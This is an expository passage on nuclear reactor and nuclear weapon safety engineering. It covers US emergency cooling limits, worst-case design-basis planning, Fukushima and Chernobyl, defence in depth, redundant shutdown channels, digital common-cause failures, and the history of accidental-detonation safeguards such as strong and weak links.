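The analyst then compares the result with limits in section 50.46 of the US federal regulations. The hottest part of the cladding, the zirconium alloy tube around the fuel, must stay at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C). Oxidation may consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and may produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The fuel must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

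The temperature and oxidation limits exist because hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and leaves the cladding brittle, so it can shatter when cold emergency water reaches it. A rod that breaks in two may still be coolable, but a heap of fragments is much harder to cool.

Even the pessimistic version of this calculation was too optimistic in places. Otway writes that small-scale tests begun in 1969 exposed deficiencies in the computer models behind the emergency cooling systems. In some tests of that period, emergency water escaped through the break before it could reach the core, so analysts afterwards assumed that water delivered during the initial blowdown was lost. Later research found that cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal use and that the hydrogen speeds up embrittlement in an accident, according to the NRC's proposed rule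 of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Some fuel may therefore need a limit below 2,200°F to stay ductile.

### What US rules now require

The 2,200°F limit is still law for water-cooled reactors licensed under section 50.46, and the 2026 proposal would keep it. The proposal would also add an alternative, section 50.46a, which would require applicants to address embrittlement and other kinds of cladding damage. Under that alternative, the 2,200°F figure would appear only in guidance.

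One petition, citing German practice, asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% in a small pipe break and 10% in a large one. The NRC refused in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025).

The largest pipe is very unlikely to sever suddenly, and plant owners have long argued that this accident should not determine so much of the design. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed a voluntary alternative under which the largest breaks would have received a more realistic analysis, but the agency never made it final. Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025) describes a narrower change, in draft guidance that would let NRC staff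 treat breaks at certain locations as beyond-design-basis accidents.

Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules that took effect on April 29, 2026, has no fuel temperature limit. The NRC (2026) designed it for many kinds of reactor, including some that use neither water nor zirconium cladding, for which the 2,200°F limit would be irrelevant. An applicant must still analyse at least one design-basis accident, but the test is the radiation dose outside the plant. NRC rules set the threshold at 25 rem, both for someone at the boundary of the exclusion area during any two hours and for someone further out, at the edge of the low-population zone, for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The NRC explains in a footnote that 25 rem is a reference value for judging designs, not an acceptable dose to the public in an emergency.

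A dose limit leaves more to the designer than a fuel temperature limit, which requires the design to stop an accident at an early stage. A dose limit allows damage to the fuel if other barriers hold the radioactive material. This is reasonable for a reactor whose fuel can tolerate very high temperatures, but it makes the safety argument depend more heavily on calculating how much material gets past each barrier.

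Part 53 applicants must also consider other event sequences, from anticipated to very unlikely ones. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) gives the frequency bands that one method uses to sort them. Anticipated sequences happen at least once in 100 years at a given plant, unlikely ones between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and very unlikely ones between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years.

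### Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan chose too mild a worst case. In the 1960s, they planned for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, based on the waves that reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's operator, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On March 11, 2011, waves of roughly 14 metres flooded the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

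The earthquake had already cut the outside power supply, and the diesel generators had started as intended. About 50 minutes later, the sea flooded generators, switchgear and batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 generators still supplied power, to the two reactors on higher ground. At Units 1 and 2, the operators also lost most of their instruments and control room lighting. The fuel in three reactors melted.

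The single-failure criterion did not protect the plant from the flood. The plant could cope with the loss of any one generator, but the flood was a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several protections counted as separate. Under Japanese guidance, designers also did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power (a station blackout), because workers were expected to restore the power lines or the generators.

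Such a wave was foreseeable. A similar tsunami had struck the same coast in 869, and in 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government forecast of possible earthquakes to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. TEPCO's managers referred the question to an engineering society for further study. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake's centre, stood on ground about 14.8 metres above the sea. The earthquake lowered the land by a metre and the waves reached about 13 metres, so the plant's main buildings escaped by less than a metre.

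Design-basis analysis depends too much on the choice of wave height. Its defenders can fairly say that Fukushima was designed for the wrong wave and Onagawa for a better one, but the method gives almost no protection once a wave exceeds the chosen height. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, in which a slightly worse event causes a much worse outcome. A wave just below Fukushima's 10-metre ground level would have left most of the plant's electrical equipment dry, but the actual wave was a few metres higher and disabled nearly all of it.

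Regulators responded in two ways. The simpler was to increase the size of the tsunami that plants had to plan for. Japan's 2013 rules required each plant to plan for one larger than any in the historical record for its site. The rules also made measures against severe accidents compulsory, whereas earlier governments had largely left them to the operators.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every US plant to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on the site at once, whatever the cause. Operators would first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally more from off-site depots. Other orders required better venting for containments like Fukushima's and more reliable water-level gauges for spent fuel pools.

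The NRC turned the main order into a permanent rule in 2019, but the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove a requirement that the strategies also work in the larger floods and earthquakes that plant operators had identified since Fukushima. They left those hazards to case-by-case review. The choice of flood still matters under a rule that doesn't specify the cause of an accident, because a portable generator is of little use if the flood that disables the installed ones also reaches the shed where it is stored.

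The NRC already had narrower rules of this kind. In the 1980s, after studies and operating experience showed the danger, it required plants to withstand a station blackout for a specified time and to prepare for a failure of the emergency shutdown system. The NRC now cites both rules as evidence that plants can deal adequately with beyond-design-basis events without meeting every requirement for design-basis events. That may be true of the events on its list, but the NRC wrote the blackout rule on the assumption that operators would restore power within hours, and the operators at Fukushima did not.

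### Why weapon designers gave up listing accidents

Weapon designers began with lists too, and the Department of Defense still divides conditions into normal and abnormal environments. But accidents combine abnormal environments. A bomber may break up in the air, and its weapons may then hit rock and burn in spilled fuel.

A made-up example shows how quickly the combinations multiply. Suppose a weapon can suffer ten kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. If three kinds of damage strike one after another, the number of possible accidents is

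10 × 9 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 90,000

and that is before anyone varies the angle of impact or the side of the weapon that burns. Each realistic test would also destroy a weapon.

After similar crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule in 1968, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories concluded that accidents were too varied to enumerate. They also could not predict how ordinary wiring would behave in all of them. For example, scorched insulation can conduct electricity, and molten solder can connect circuits that the designers had kept apart. So they stopped trying to analyse every accident and concentrated on a few safety devices that would respond predictably to any of them.

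Reactor designers can copy the weapon designers' approach only in part, because a damaged reactor still needs working equipment to cool it. The NRC's 2012 order resembles that approach in that it assumes a function has been lost, whatever the cause. Weapon designers still have to make some choice of worst case, though, since they must decide how hot a fire and how hard an impact their safety devices have to withstand.

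### Arguments over worst-case planning

The first argument for worst-case planning is that the probabilities of accidents are unknown, and worst-case planning does not depend on them. Otway reported estimates that a catastrophic reactor accident has a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 billion per year of operation. Experience could never confirm such a figure, because 400 reactors would take 2.5 million years to accumulate a billion years of operation.

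The harm may also be irreversible. People can replace a failed pump and learn from the failure, but they cannot undo the contamination of a city. It makes sense to design for a more severe accident than may be necessary, because too much protection wastes some money, while too little could allow permanent harm.

Worst-case planning does not always require complete ignorance of the odds, either. Suppose a sea wall costs $500 million and would prevent an accident costing $200 billion, close to the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. The wall pays for itself if the chance of the accident over the plant's life exceeds

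$500 million / $200 billion = 1/400

which for a plant that runs 40 years is about 1 in 16,000 a year. An owner who knew only that such a tsunami had struck the coast about 1,100 years earlier would already have had reason to build the wall.

The pure form of worst-case planning is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. The philosopher John Rawls had already restricted the rule to cases where the probabilities are unreliable, some outcomes are intolerable, and people care little about what they could gain beyond a guaranteed minimum. Reactors meet the first two conditions fairly well, but the third is doubtful because people value electricity and the other ways of generating it also cause deaths.

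A more practical objection is that there is no natural worst case. WASH-740 assumed that half the fission products escaped, but it could have assumed that all of them did. An analysis that assumes a 15-metre wave could assume a 30-metre one. Somebody eventually has to rule out anything worse as not credible, and that is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

Regulators can make the judgement openly by setting a cut-off. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would sort events by the frequency of the initiating event, such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power. The NRC chose initiating events because calculating the frequency of whole accident sequences would typically require a full risk assessment. Under the approach described in NRC slides from an August 2026 public meeting, design-basis events would receive the traditional pessimistic analysis. For rarer events,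 analysts could assume realistic conditions and working equipment, as long as they examined the main uncertainties and any cliff edges, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. The rarest events would receive no regulatory treatment unless another rule specifically covers them. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

The proposal follows a presidential order to focus on "credible, realistic risks". A written cut-off is easier to challenge than an unstated one, but its value depends on how well anyone knows the frequency of events close to it. There are good records of plants losing outside power but almost none of the largest tsunamis, and a cut-off based on a few decades of measurements could have excluded the wave that flooded Fukushima.

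Another way to avoid choosing one worst case is to set the allowed harm from an event by how often it is expected to happen. The NRC's 2007 *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* drew this limit as a curve that allows very little harm from frequent events and more from rarer ones. The study kept some deterministic rules, including successive layers of protection, because the calculated frequencies might be wrong.

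Plant owners object most strongly to the cost. Otway expected the stricter emergency cooling criteria of the 1970s to force plants designed under the old criteria to reduce their power by about 5% on average. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity would lose 50 megawatts for as long as the restriction lasted. The NRC estimates that its whole 2026 proposal, which includes the event categories, would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

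Worst-case rules may do more harm than they prevent if they make a reactor so expensive that a utility burns oil or coal instead. Otway cites a study that found the public health risk from a nuclear plant to be lower than that from a fossil-fuelled one, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100. One defence of the rules is that some of the money buys protection against accidents nobody analysed. Spare pumping capacity installed for a broken pipe, for example, can help in other emergencies. This defence works for general-purpose equipment like pumps, but it is weaker for a feature that only helps in the one accident the analyst imagined.

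The last objection is that designing for a dramatic accident draws attention away from more likely ones. In the 1970s regulators and manufacturers concentrated on the large pipe break, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. A small leak poses different problems from a large break. The pressure can stay too high for low-pressure emergency pumps to deliver water, and the accident unfolds over hours, which gives operators time to make mistakes.

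An assumption that is pessimistic for one accident can be optimistic for another. For the large break, analysts assumed that the main coolant pumps stopped, because that was worse for the fuel. After 1979, calculations showed that in some small breaks it could be worse to keep the pumps running for a while, because they pushed more water out through the leak. The NRC told operators of the affected reactors to switch the pumps off promptly. Section 50.46 partly addresses this problem by requiring analysts to examine a range of break sizes, but they still have to work out which assumptions are pessimistic for each size.

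## Building layers of protection into a reactor

Designers may plan for the wrong accidents or analyse the right ones incorrectly, so they use defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection, each meant to hold if the ones before it fail. Some layers are equipment, while others depend on people following plans.

### The five levels

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels:

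1. Prevent abnormal operation. Manufacturers build the steel reactor vessel to withstand well over its normal pressure, and inspectors check it for cracks throughout its life.
2. Control abnormal operation before it becomes an accident. If the pressure in the cooling circuit climbs too high, a relief valve opens to let out steam and then closes again.
3. Control design-basis accidents. If a pipe breaks, emergency pumps inject water to keep the fuel from overheating.
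4. Limit a severe accident. If the fuel melts anyway, operators at some plants can relieve the pressure in the containment through filters that catch much of the radioactive material.
5. Protect the public from a release. The authorities carry out an emergency plan, which may include evacuating people, telling them to stay indoors and restricting contaminated food.

The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a second-level device, and its failure caused an accident that the third level had to control.

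The IAEA gives priority to prevention because equipment behaves less predictably as a plant moves away from normal conditions. It also insists on emergency plans outside the plant, even where the other four levels of protection look sufficient. The remaining levels do not justify running a plant with one missing, and plans for managing a severe accident do not excuse a poor design.

Having several independent levels also makes safety easier to demonstrate. Tests can rarely confirm that a single system fails only once in a million demands, but three independent systems that each fail once in 100 demands achieve the same result:

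1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers can measure a failure rate of 1 in 100 from ordinary testing and operating records, but testing each of the three systems separately cannot show that they fail independently.

Some failures have no second level of protection. If the reactor vessel suddenly burst, the emergency pumps would have nothing to fill, so designers rely on good steel, wide safety margins and regular inspection to prevent a burst.

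International standards require the levels to be independent only "as far as is practicable". The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed the scheme after Fukushima, where one flood disabled equipment at several levels. Some regulators had split the third level in two and others had proposed a sixth, but no revised version was universally accepted, according to the NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). The NEA concluded that the concept was still valid but plants needed to apply it better, especially against external hazards. That is a fair reading of Fukushima, where adding or dividing levels would not have prevented the flooding.

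### Levels are not barriers

A water-cooled reactor typically has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel, its cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment. The first four levels of defence exist mainly to keep these barriers intact, while the fifth deals with the consequences if they fail.

A broken pipe shows how barriers differ from levels of protection. The break opens the third barrier, the cooling circuit. The emergency pumps, which are third-level equipment, are then meant to preserve the first two barriers, the fuel and its cladding, by keeping them cool. Meanwhile, the fourth barrier, the containment, holds the escaping steam.

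A long loss of cooling can defeat all four barriers, so they are not four independent chances of stopping a release. Some barriers are also missing at times. During refuelling, workers open the reactor vessel while the fuel is still producing decay heat, and the IAEA calls for special attention to such periods.

### The design rules and their costs

Fail-safe equipment leaves the system in a safe condition when a part breaks or loses power. In a typical pressurized water reactor, electromagnetic devices hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the devices release the rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds. The drawback is that a minor electrical fault can shut down a healthy plant. Fail-safe design also works only if designers know which position is safe. Control rods should always go in, but a valve that must close in one accident to seal the containment may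 have to open in another to let cooling water through.

The single-failure criterion protects against the loss of any one component at the worst moment. Meeting it requires at least one spare for every essential component, and often more, because some equipment may be under repair when an emergency happens. The EPR, a European reactor design, has four sets of its main safety systems, partly so that one can fail while another is out for maintenance.

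The usual way to meet the criterion is redundancy, which means installing more copies of a component than the job needs. Redundancy works well against random faults such as a worn bearing. But each extra copy costs money, needs testing and gives technicians another chance to make a mistake. Redundancy is also weak against anything that affects every copy, which is why the next two rules exist.

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. In *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2016) describes a boiling water reactor with five pump systems that can supply water to the core. One drives its pump with steam from the reactor instead of an electric motor. At Fukushima's Unit 2, a pump of this kind ran for nearly three days after the flood. It still depends on working valves and a pool of water cool enough to condense the exhaust steam, among other things. Each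 type of equipment also requires its own spare parts, procedures and training.

US rules require a nuclear plant to have two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction. The systems must work on different principles, and one must use control rods. In a pressurized water reactor, the other normally adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water. This second system can be slower than the rods, because it has to handle planned changes in power, while the rods have to cope with sudden disturbances.

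Physical separation protects against fires, floods and flying debris. In 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, because cables for equipment that counted as redundant ran close together. NRC fire rules for older plants now allow several ways to protect redundant cables in the same area. One is a wall that can withstand a fire for three hours. Another is a gap of at least 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment. Separation is expensive because it needs more rooms and walls and longer cables, and owners can seldom add it cheaply to a finished plant.

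Passive cooling relies on natural processes such as gravity and evaporation instead of powered pumps. The two newer reactors at Plant Vogtle, both AP1000s, each have a large water tank above the steel containment. In an accident, valves open and water runs down the outside of the steel, carrying away heat as it evaporates. The tank holds enough for about three days, after which workers must refill it or supply water from elsewhere. This protects against a loss of electricity like the one that caused fuel to melt at Fukushima.

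Passive systems have weaknesses too. The forces that move the water are often much weaker than a pump's, so trapped gas or a partly blocked pipe can disrupt the flow more easily. Accident conditions are hard to reproduce in a full-size test. A heavy tank high on a building needs strong supports to survive an earthquake. Many passive systems still depend on a valve opening at the right time.

### Two votes out of four

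The equipment that triggers a reactor shutdown can fail in two ways. It may do nothing in an emergency, or it may shut down a reactor that has nothing wrong with it. Many plants use four channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and shut the reactor down when any two channels send a shutdown signal.

Suppose each channel fails to act once in 1,000 demands, and the channels fail independently. The group fails only if three or four channels fail together. There are four possible sets of three, so the probability is

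4 × (1/1,000)³ × 999/1,000 + (1/1,000)⁴ ≈ 4/1,000,000,000

or about one failure in 250 million demands. A single channel would fail 250,000 times as often.

Needless shutdowns require a separate assumption, because a channel's record in emergencies does not reveal how often it gives false alarms. Suppose each channel sends a false signal during one hour in every 1,000. With only one channel, the reactor would shut down needlessly about nine times a year. With four, two channels must send false signals in the same hour. There are six possible pairs, so the hourly probability is about

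6 × (1/1,000)² = 6/1,000,000

Since a year has 8,760 hours, this comes to one needless shutdown in about 19 years.

| Signals needed for a shutdown | Fails to act | Acts needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 1,000 demands | 9 times a year |
| Either of two | 1 in 1 million | 18 times a year |
| Both of two | 1 in 500 | Once in 114 years |
| Any two of three | 1 in 333,000 | Once in 38 years |
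| Any two of four | 1 in 250 million | Once in 19 years |

With two channels, designers can reduce one kind of failure only by making the other more common, but with three they can reduce both. A fourth channel is especially useful during maintenance, because when technicians take one out of service, the other three can still work as a two-out-of-three system. A plant with only three channels would be down to two, and would have to choose between the second and third rows of the table.

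Needless shutdowns cost money and add risk. Each one changes temperatures and pressures quickly and puts the cooling systems to work, so something else could fail.

The figure of 1 in 250 million is still far too low to believe, because the calculation leaves out errors that affect all four sensors at once. One technician who sets them all wrongly can make the whole group fail.

### Chernobyl's shutdown rods

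On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant were running Unit 4 at low power for a test. They had withdrawn nearly all of the reactor's 211 control rods, leaving fewer in the core than their instructions allowed. Then they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and motors began to drive the rods in from above.

A long section of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, hung beneath the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water below it. As the rod moved down, the graphite displaced this water, and the chain reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part, still near the top, could slow it. The extra heat boiled more of the cooling water, and in this type of reactor the added steam increased the power further. The reactor exploded within seconds.

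Analysts disagree about whether the rods started the final surge or worsened one that had already begun. Either way, the shutdown system first added power when operators needed it to reduce power. This broke the fail-safe rule, which for a shutdown system must mean that the equipment reduces power from the moment it starts to move, not only once it is fully in place.

No part had to break for this to happen. Having many rods did not help, because most had the same flaw and moved together. The rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in, which was too slow to stop the surge. Chernobyl also lacked a fast, independent shutdown system based on a different principle.

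Soviet specialists had observed the effect in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but they had not corrected the rods at Chernobyl. After the accident, engineers modified the rods in the remaining reactors of this type and added a faster shutdown system. The IAEA also concludes from Chernobyl that a country needs an effective regulator and a strong safety culture. The failure to act on the Ignalina results supports that view.

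### Why four copies of a program can fail together

Plants are replacing some older protection systems, which use relays and analogue circuits, with digital systems that are easier to maintain. Software fails when particular conditions expose a mistake in its design, not because it wears out as a relay does. Every copy of the program contains the same mistake.

Four channels monitoring the same reactor receive similar readings at about the same time. If an unusual combination of pressure and temperature makes one channel calculate the wrong answer, the other three will probably do the same. Voting won't catch the error, because the channels agree. If the combination occurs in one emergency out of 10,000, the group will fail at least that often, however reliable its hardware.

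The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital systems, warns that such mistakes can survive normal design checks and testing. Yet the NRC classes these common-cause failures as beyond-design-basis events, so applicants may analyse them with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. The guidance also acknowledges that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely the failures are. The NRC's lenient treatment is therefore based on a judgement that they are rare, without a measured rate to support it.

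#### Keeping control apart from protection

A control system adjusts the reactor during normal operation, while a protection system intervenes when something goes wrong. US rules limit the connections between the two. If both used the same power sensor and it began to read too low, the control system would raise the power to correct the apparent shortfall, and the protection system would not detect the rise. With separate sensors, the protection system could still detect it. The protection system must be able to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the control system, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods.

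Digital networks make separation harder because they can carry a fault from one system to another. Draft advice in the NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) calls for each protection channel to process its signals independently of the other channels and of outside systems. The NRC also accepts hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so people can read information from a safety system but cannot send it commands over the same connection.

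#### Keeping the software simple

NRC guidance gives designers a strong reason to keep programs small, though it sets no maximum size. An applicant can use testing to rule out a shared software mistake only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program.

Twenty inputs that can each be on or off have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A computer running 1,000 tests a second could test them all in under 18 minutes. Forty inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take the same computer about 35 years. Testing different sequences of inputs would take much longer, and a large language model has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

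The draft guidance also calls for repeatable behaviour: the same inputs under the same conditions must always produce the same outputs. This makes a program easier to check but does not ensure that its outputs are correct.

#### Providing a different backup

The NRC asks applicants to assume that a shared software failure has occurred and work out its effects on the plant. Applicants must show that they can prevent the failure, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little risk. If the risk is significant and nothing else deals with it adequately, the plant must have a diverse backup, one unlikely to fail for the same reason.

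The backup may do the same job or a different one that achieves the same protection. It does not have to meet every standard for safety equipment, but it must be good enough to work under accident conditions. It can be a person pressing a button, if that person has enough time. The control room must also have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must be unlikely to fail along with the digital system, unless the applicant shows that another arrangement is as safe.

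These demands loosened in 2023, when the commissioners let applicants use risk calculations to argue that a diverse automatic backup was unnecessary. The change avoids spending money on unlikely failures, but it relies on probabilities that are hard to estimate for software.

EPRI argues that diversity is sometimes the wrong remedy, because a second program makes the whole system more complicated and does little good if both teams of programmers work from the same mistaken specification. EPRI favours defensive design, which aims to remove whole classes of mistakes or keep anything from triggering them. One such measure might be a watchdog timer, a separate device that puts equipment in its safe state if the software stops sending regular signals. It would catch a frozen program but might miss one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that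 regulators in different countries agree that digital systems need diversity and defence in depth, but accept different methods of showing that a plant has enough.

A backup can also cause trouble by starting when it isn't needed or by starting only partly. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts partly while its displays show a full start. Operators may take longer to notice and correct this than if the system had not started at all. Designers therefore have to examine false starts and misleading displays as well as total failures.

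#### Rules in transition

The law is less specific than the guidance. The main standard for new safety systems dates from 1991 and has no clause devoted to common-cause failure. In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting a newer version that has one. Only the first sentence of the clause would be binding. It requires designers to address common-cause failures that could disable a safety function, but lets them choose how.

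The broader licensing proposal of July 2026 would also loosen the underlying design criteria. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), applicants could depart from them without a formal exemption. This makes sense where criteria were written for water-cooled reactors and do not fit newer designs. But applicants might also use this freedom to drop a layer of protection based on a calculation that turns out to be wrong.

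## Preventing an accidental nuclear detonation

Until the late 1950s, the United States kept its nuclear bombs safe mainly by leaving them incomplete. The core, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, travelled in a separate container, and a crew member put it into the bomb shortly before use. If the aircraft crashed before then, the conventional explosives might go off, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion.

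Sealed weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already inside, ended this simple safeguard. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, by the Sandia engineer Wolfgang (2012), gives several reasons for the change: workers received less radiation, nobody had to perform a delicate operation in mid-air, and the military could put warheads on long-range missiles, where nobody can insert a core in flight. But accidents could now happen to complete weapons, with only switches and similar devices keeping electricity away from the detonators.

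Senior officers were confident in those devices. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor" in 1958, and that an officer told President Eisenhower the probability "approaches zero". But a classified Sandia survey the next year, apparently written by the physicist Carl Carlson, described safety as a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons ready for use.

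Many of the switches could move by accident because small motors moved them using current from the aircraft. Weaver explains that a loose wire, a short circuit or a bored crew member playing with the controls could supply the same current. Other devices operated only after sensing acceleration or a particular air pressure, which an accidental fall could also produce.

### Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. As the aircraft broke up, two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons.

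The first bomb went through almost the whole sequence of a deliberate attack. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructs the events from a Sandia film and a formerly secret 1987 review. As the bomb bay twisted, it pulled out a safety pin that the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit. As the bomb fell, its power supply came on, its pressure switches and timer operated, and its parachute opened. When it reached the ground, it sent a firing signal. One switch, which the crew had left at "safe", kept the signal from setting off the weapon.

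The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier and the bomb hit the ground at high speed. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also wrecked the electrical contacts inside. The 1987 review states that the conventional explosives went off, while Weaver and Wolfgang both write that the bomb broke apart without an explosion. Searchers never recovered one part of the bomb, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

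In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised a nuclear weapon safety department at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident in a memo titled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarizes his findings. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one was of no use in the air and the B-52's break-up defeated two more. A single low-voltage switch therefore "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Jones concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert, because a disintegrating B-52 was likely to release its bombs in a nearly normal way.

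Maggelet (2013), who has written a blog on nuclear weapon accidents, argues that the alarm is unfounded because two crew members had to act before the aircraft could supply the power to turn the last switch. He describes normal operation fairly, but he assumes that current can reach a switch only in the normal way. According to the Sandia film, switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in some 30 incidents. Nobody can calculate a probability for Goldsboro from those incidents without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but they do show that the last switch was a poor safeguard to rely on alone.

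### Plutonium in Spain and Greenland

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven people. The conventional explosives in at least two of the B-52's four bombs detonated on the ground and scattered plutonium. Another bomb lay in the Mediterranean until April. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States.

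Two years later, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. One crew member died, and fire destroyed all four bombs. The clean-up took four months and removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but within two months of Thule the Pentagon issued the Walske criteria. In 1968 Sandia set up a group to find out whether existing weapons could meet them.

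### The burned board room

Too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, so engineers began exposing components to fire and crushing to see what happened. Weaver writes that the results shocked even the safety specialists. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray signal could force switches closed.

The engineers displayed the damaged parts to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials in what they called the "burned board room". The usual way to argue that a weapon was safe was to trace its wiring diagram and count the switches that had to close before current reached the detonators. The damaged parts undermined this argument because a weapon no longer matches its diagram after a fire.

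The National Security Archive (2022) published a history of the work by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official. He recalled that some defence officials "reacted so angrily" to the demonstration that their comments "defied reason". The officials took the briefing as an attack on their management of the stockpile.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

By 1972 Sandia had developed an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and the Air Force received its first bomb that used it in 1977. The approach rests on three principles.

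A barrier isolates the parts that could start a detonation from stray electricity. The barrier needs an opening for the proper signals, and a switch called a strong link controls that opening. The strong link stays safe when damaged, so it should still block electricity if a crash breaks it.

Incompatibility means that the strong link operates only on a signal unlike anything an accident could produce. Designers use a long, particular pattern, known as the unique signal, rather than a steady current, which any battery or damaged cable can supply. The weapon does not store this pattern, so no short circuit can release it. If a strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position. A second strong link typically responds to the motion of the intended flight.

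Inoperability covers accidents too severe for any barrier to withstand. Jet fuel and rocket propellant burn hot enough to weaken even exotic alloys, so designers include a weak link, a vital part built to fail first and disable the weapon. It often contains a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barriers and strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the arrangement to a steel padlock and an ice-cream bar in the same fire. The bar melts long before the padlock softens, so a weapon that needs an intact bar to detonate is already disabled by then.

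In every credible fire, a weapon's weak link must stop working before its strong links do. Weapon engineers call this a thermal race. A fire that heated only one side of the weapon might damage the strong links while the weak link stayed cool, so designers put the strong and weak links in the same place, where they should experience the same heat.

Engineers still have to predict that a strong link won't close without its pattern and that a weak link will fail before the strong links do, but they can test these small parts on a bench.

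### One in a million without a million tests

Testing has limits even for small parts. If a device fails with probability p in each test, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than p, engineers need enough successful tests that

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n is about 3,000. For a rate of 1 in a million, n is about 3 million, far more devices than the factories would ever make.

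Designers therefore divide the claim between independent subsystems, as reactor engineers do with successive levels of protection. If a crash defeats each of two strong links once in 1,000 times, it defeats both with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which meets the Walske limit for an accident. In normal conditions, a third safety device is also intact, and a third factor of 1/1,000 gives the required 1 in a billion. Wolfgang's example allows for the loss of the third device in an accident, which is why the calculation for accidents has only two factors.

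In a serious fire, multiplying the failure probabilities no longer works. Once the fire may have softened the strong links, the claim of 1 in a million depends entirely on the weak link having already failed. The evidence for that is the gap between the temperatures at which the two kinds of link fail. A wide gap is good evidence, arguably better than a count of successful tests, but it shows only that the safety system is very unlikely to fail, so "1 in a million" is more a label for high confidence than a measurement.

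The argument also assumes that the factory built the parts as designed, that they have aged as expected, and that the accident is no worse than those in the weapon's specification. Above all, it assumes that the subsystems fail independently, which Weaver concedes is harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

### When only the conventional explosive goes off

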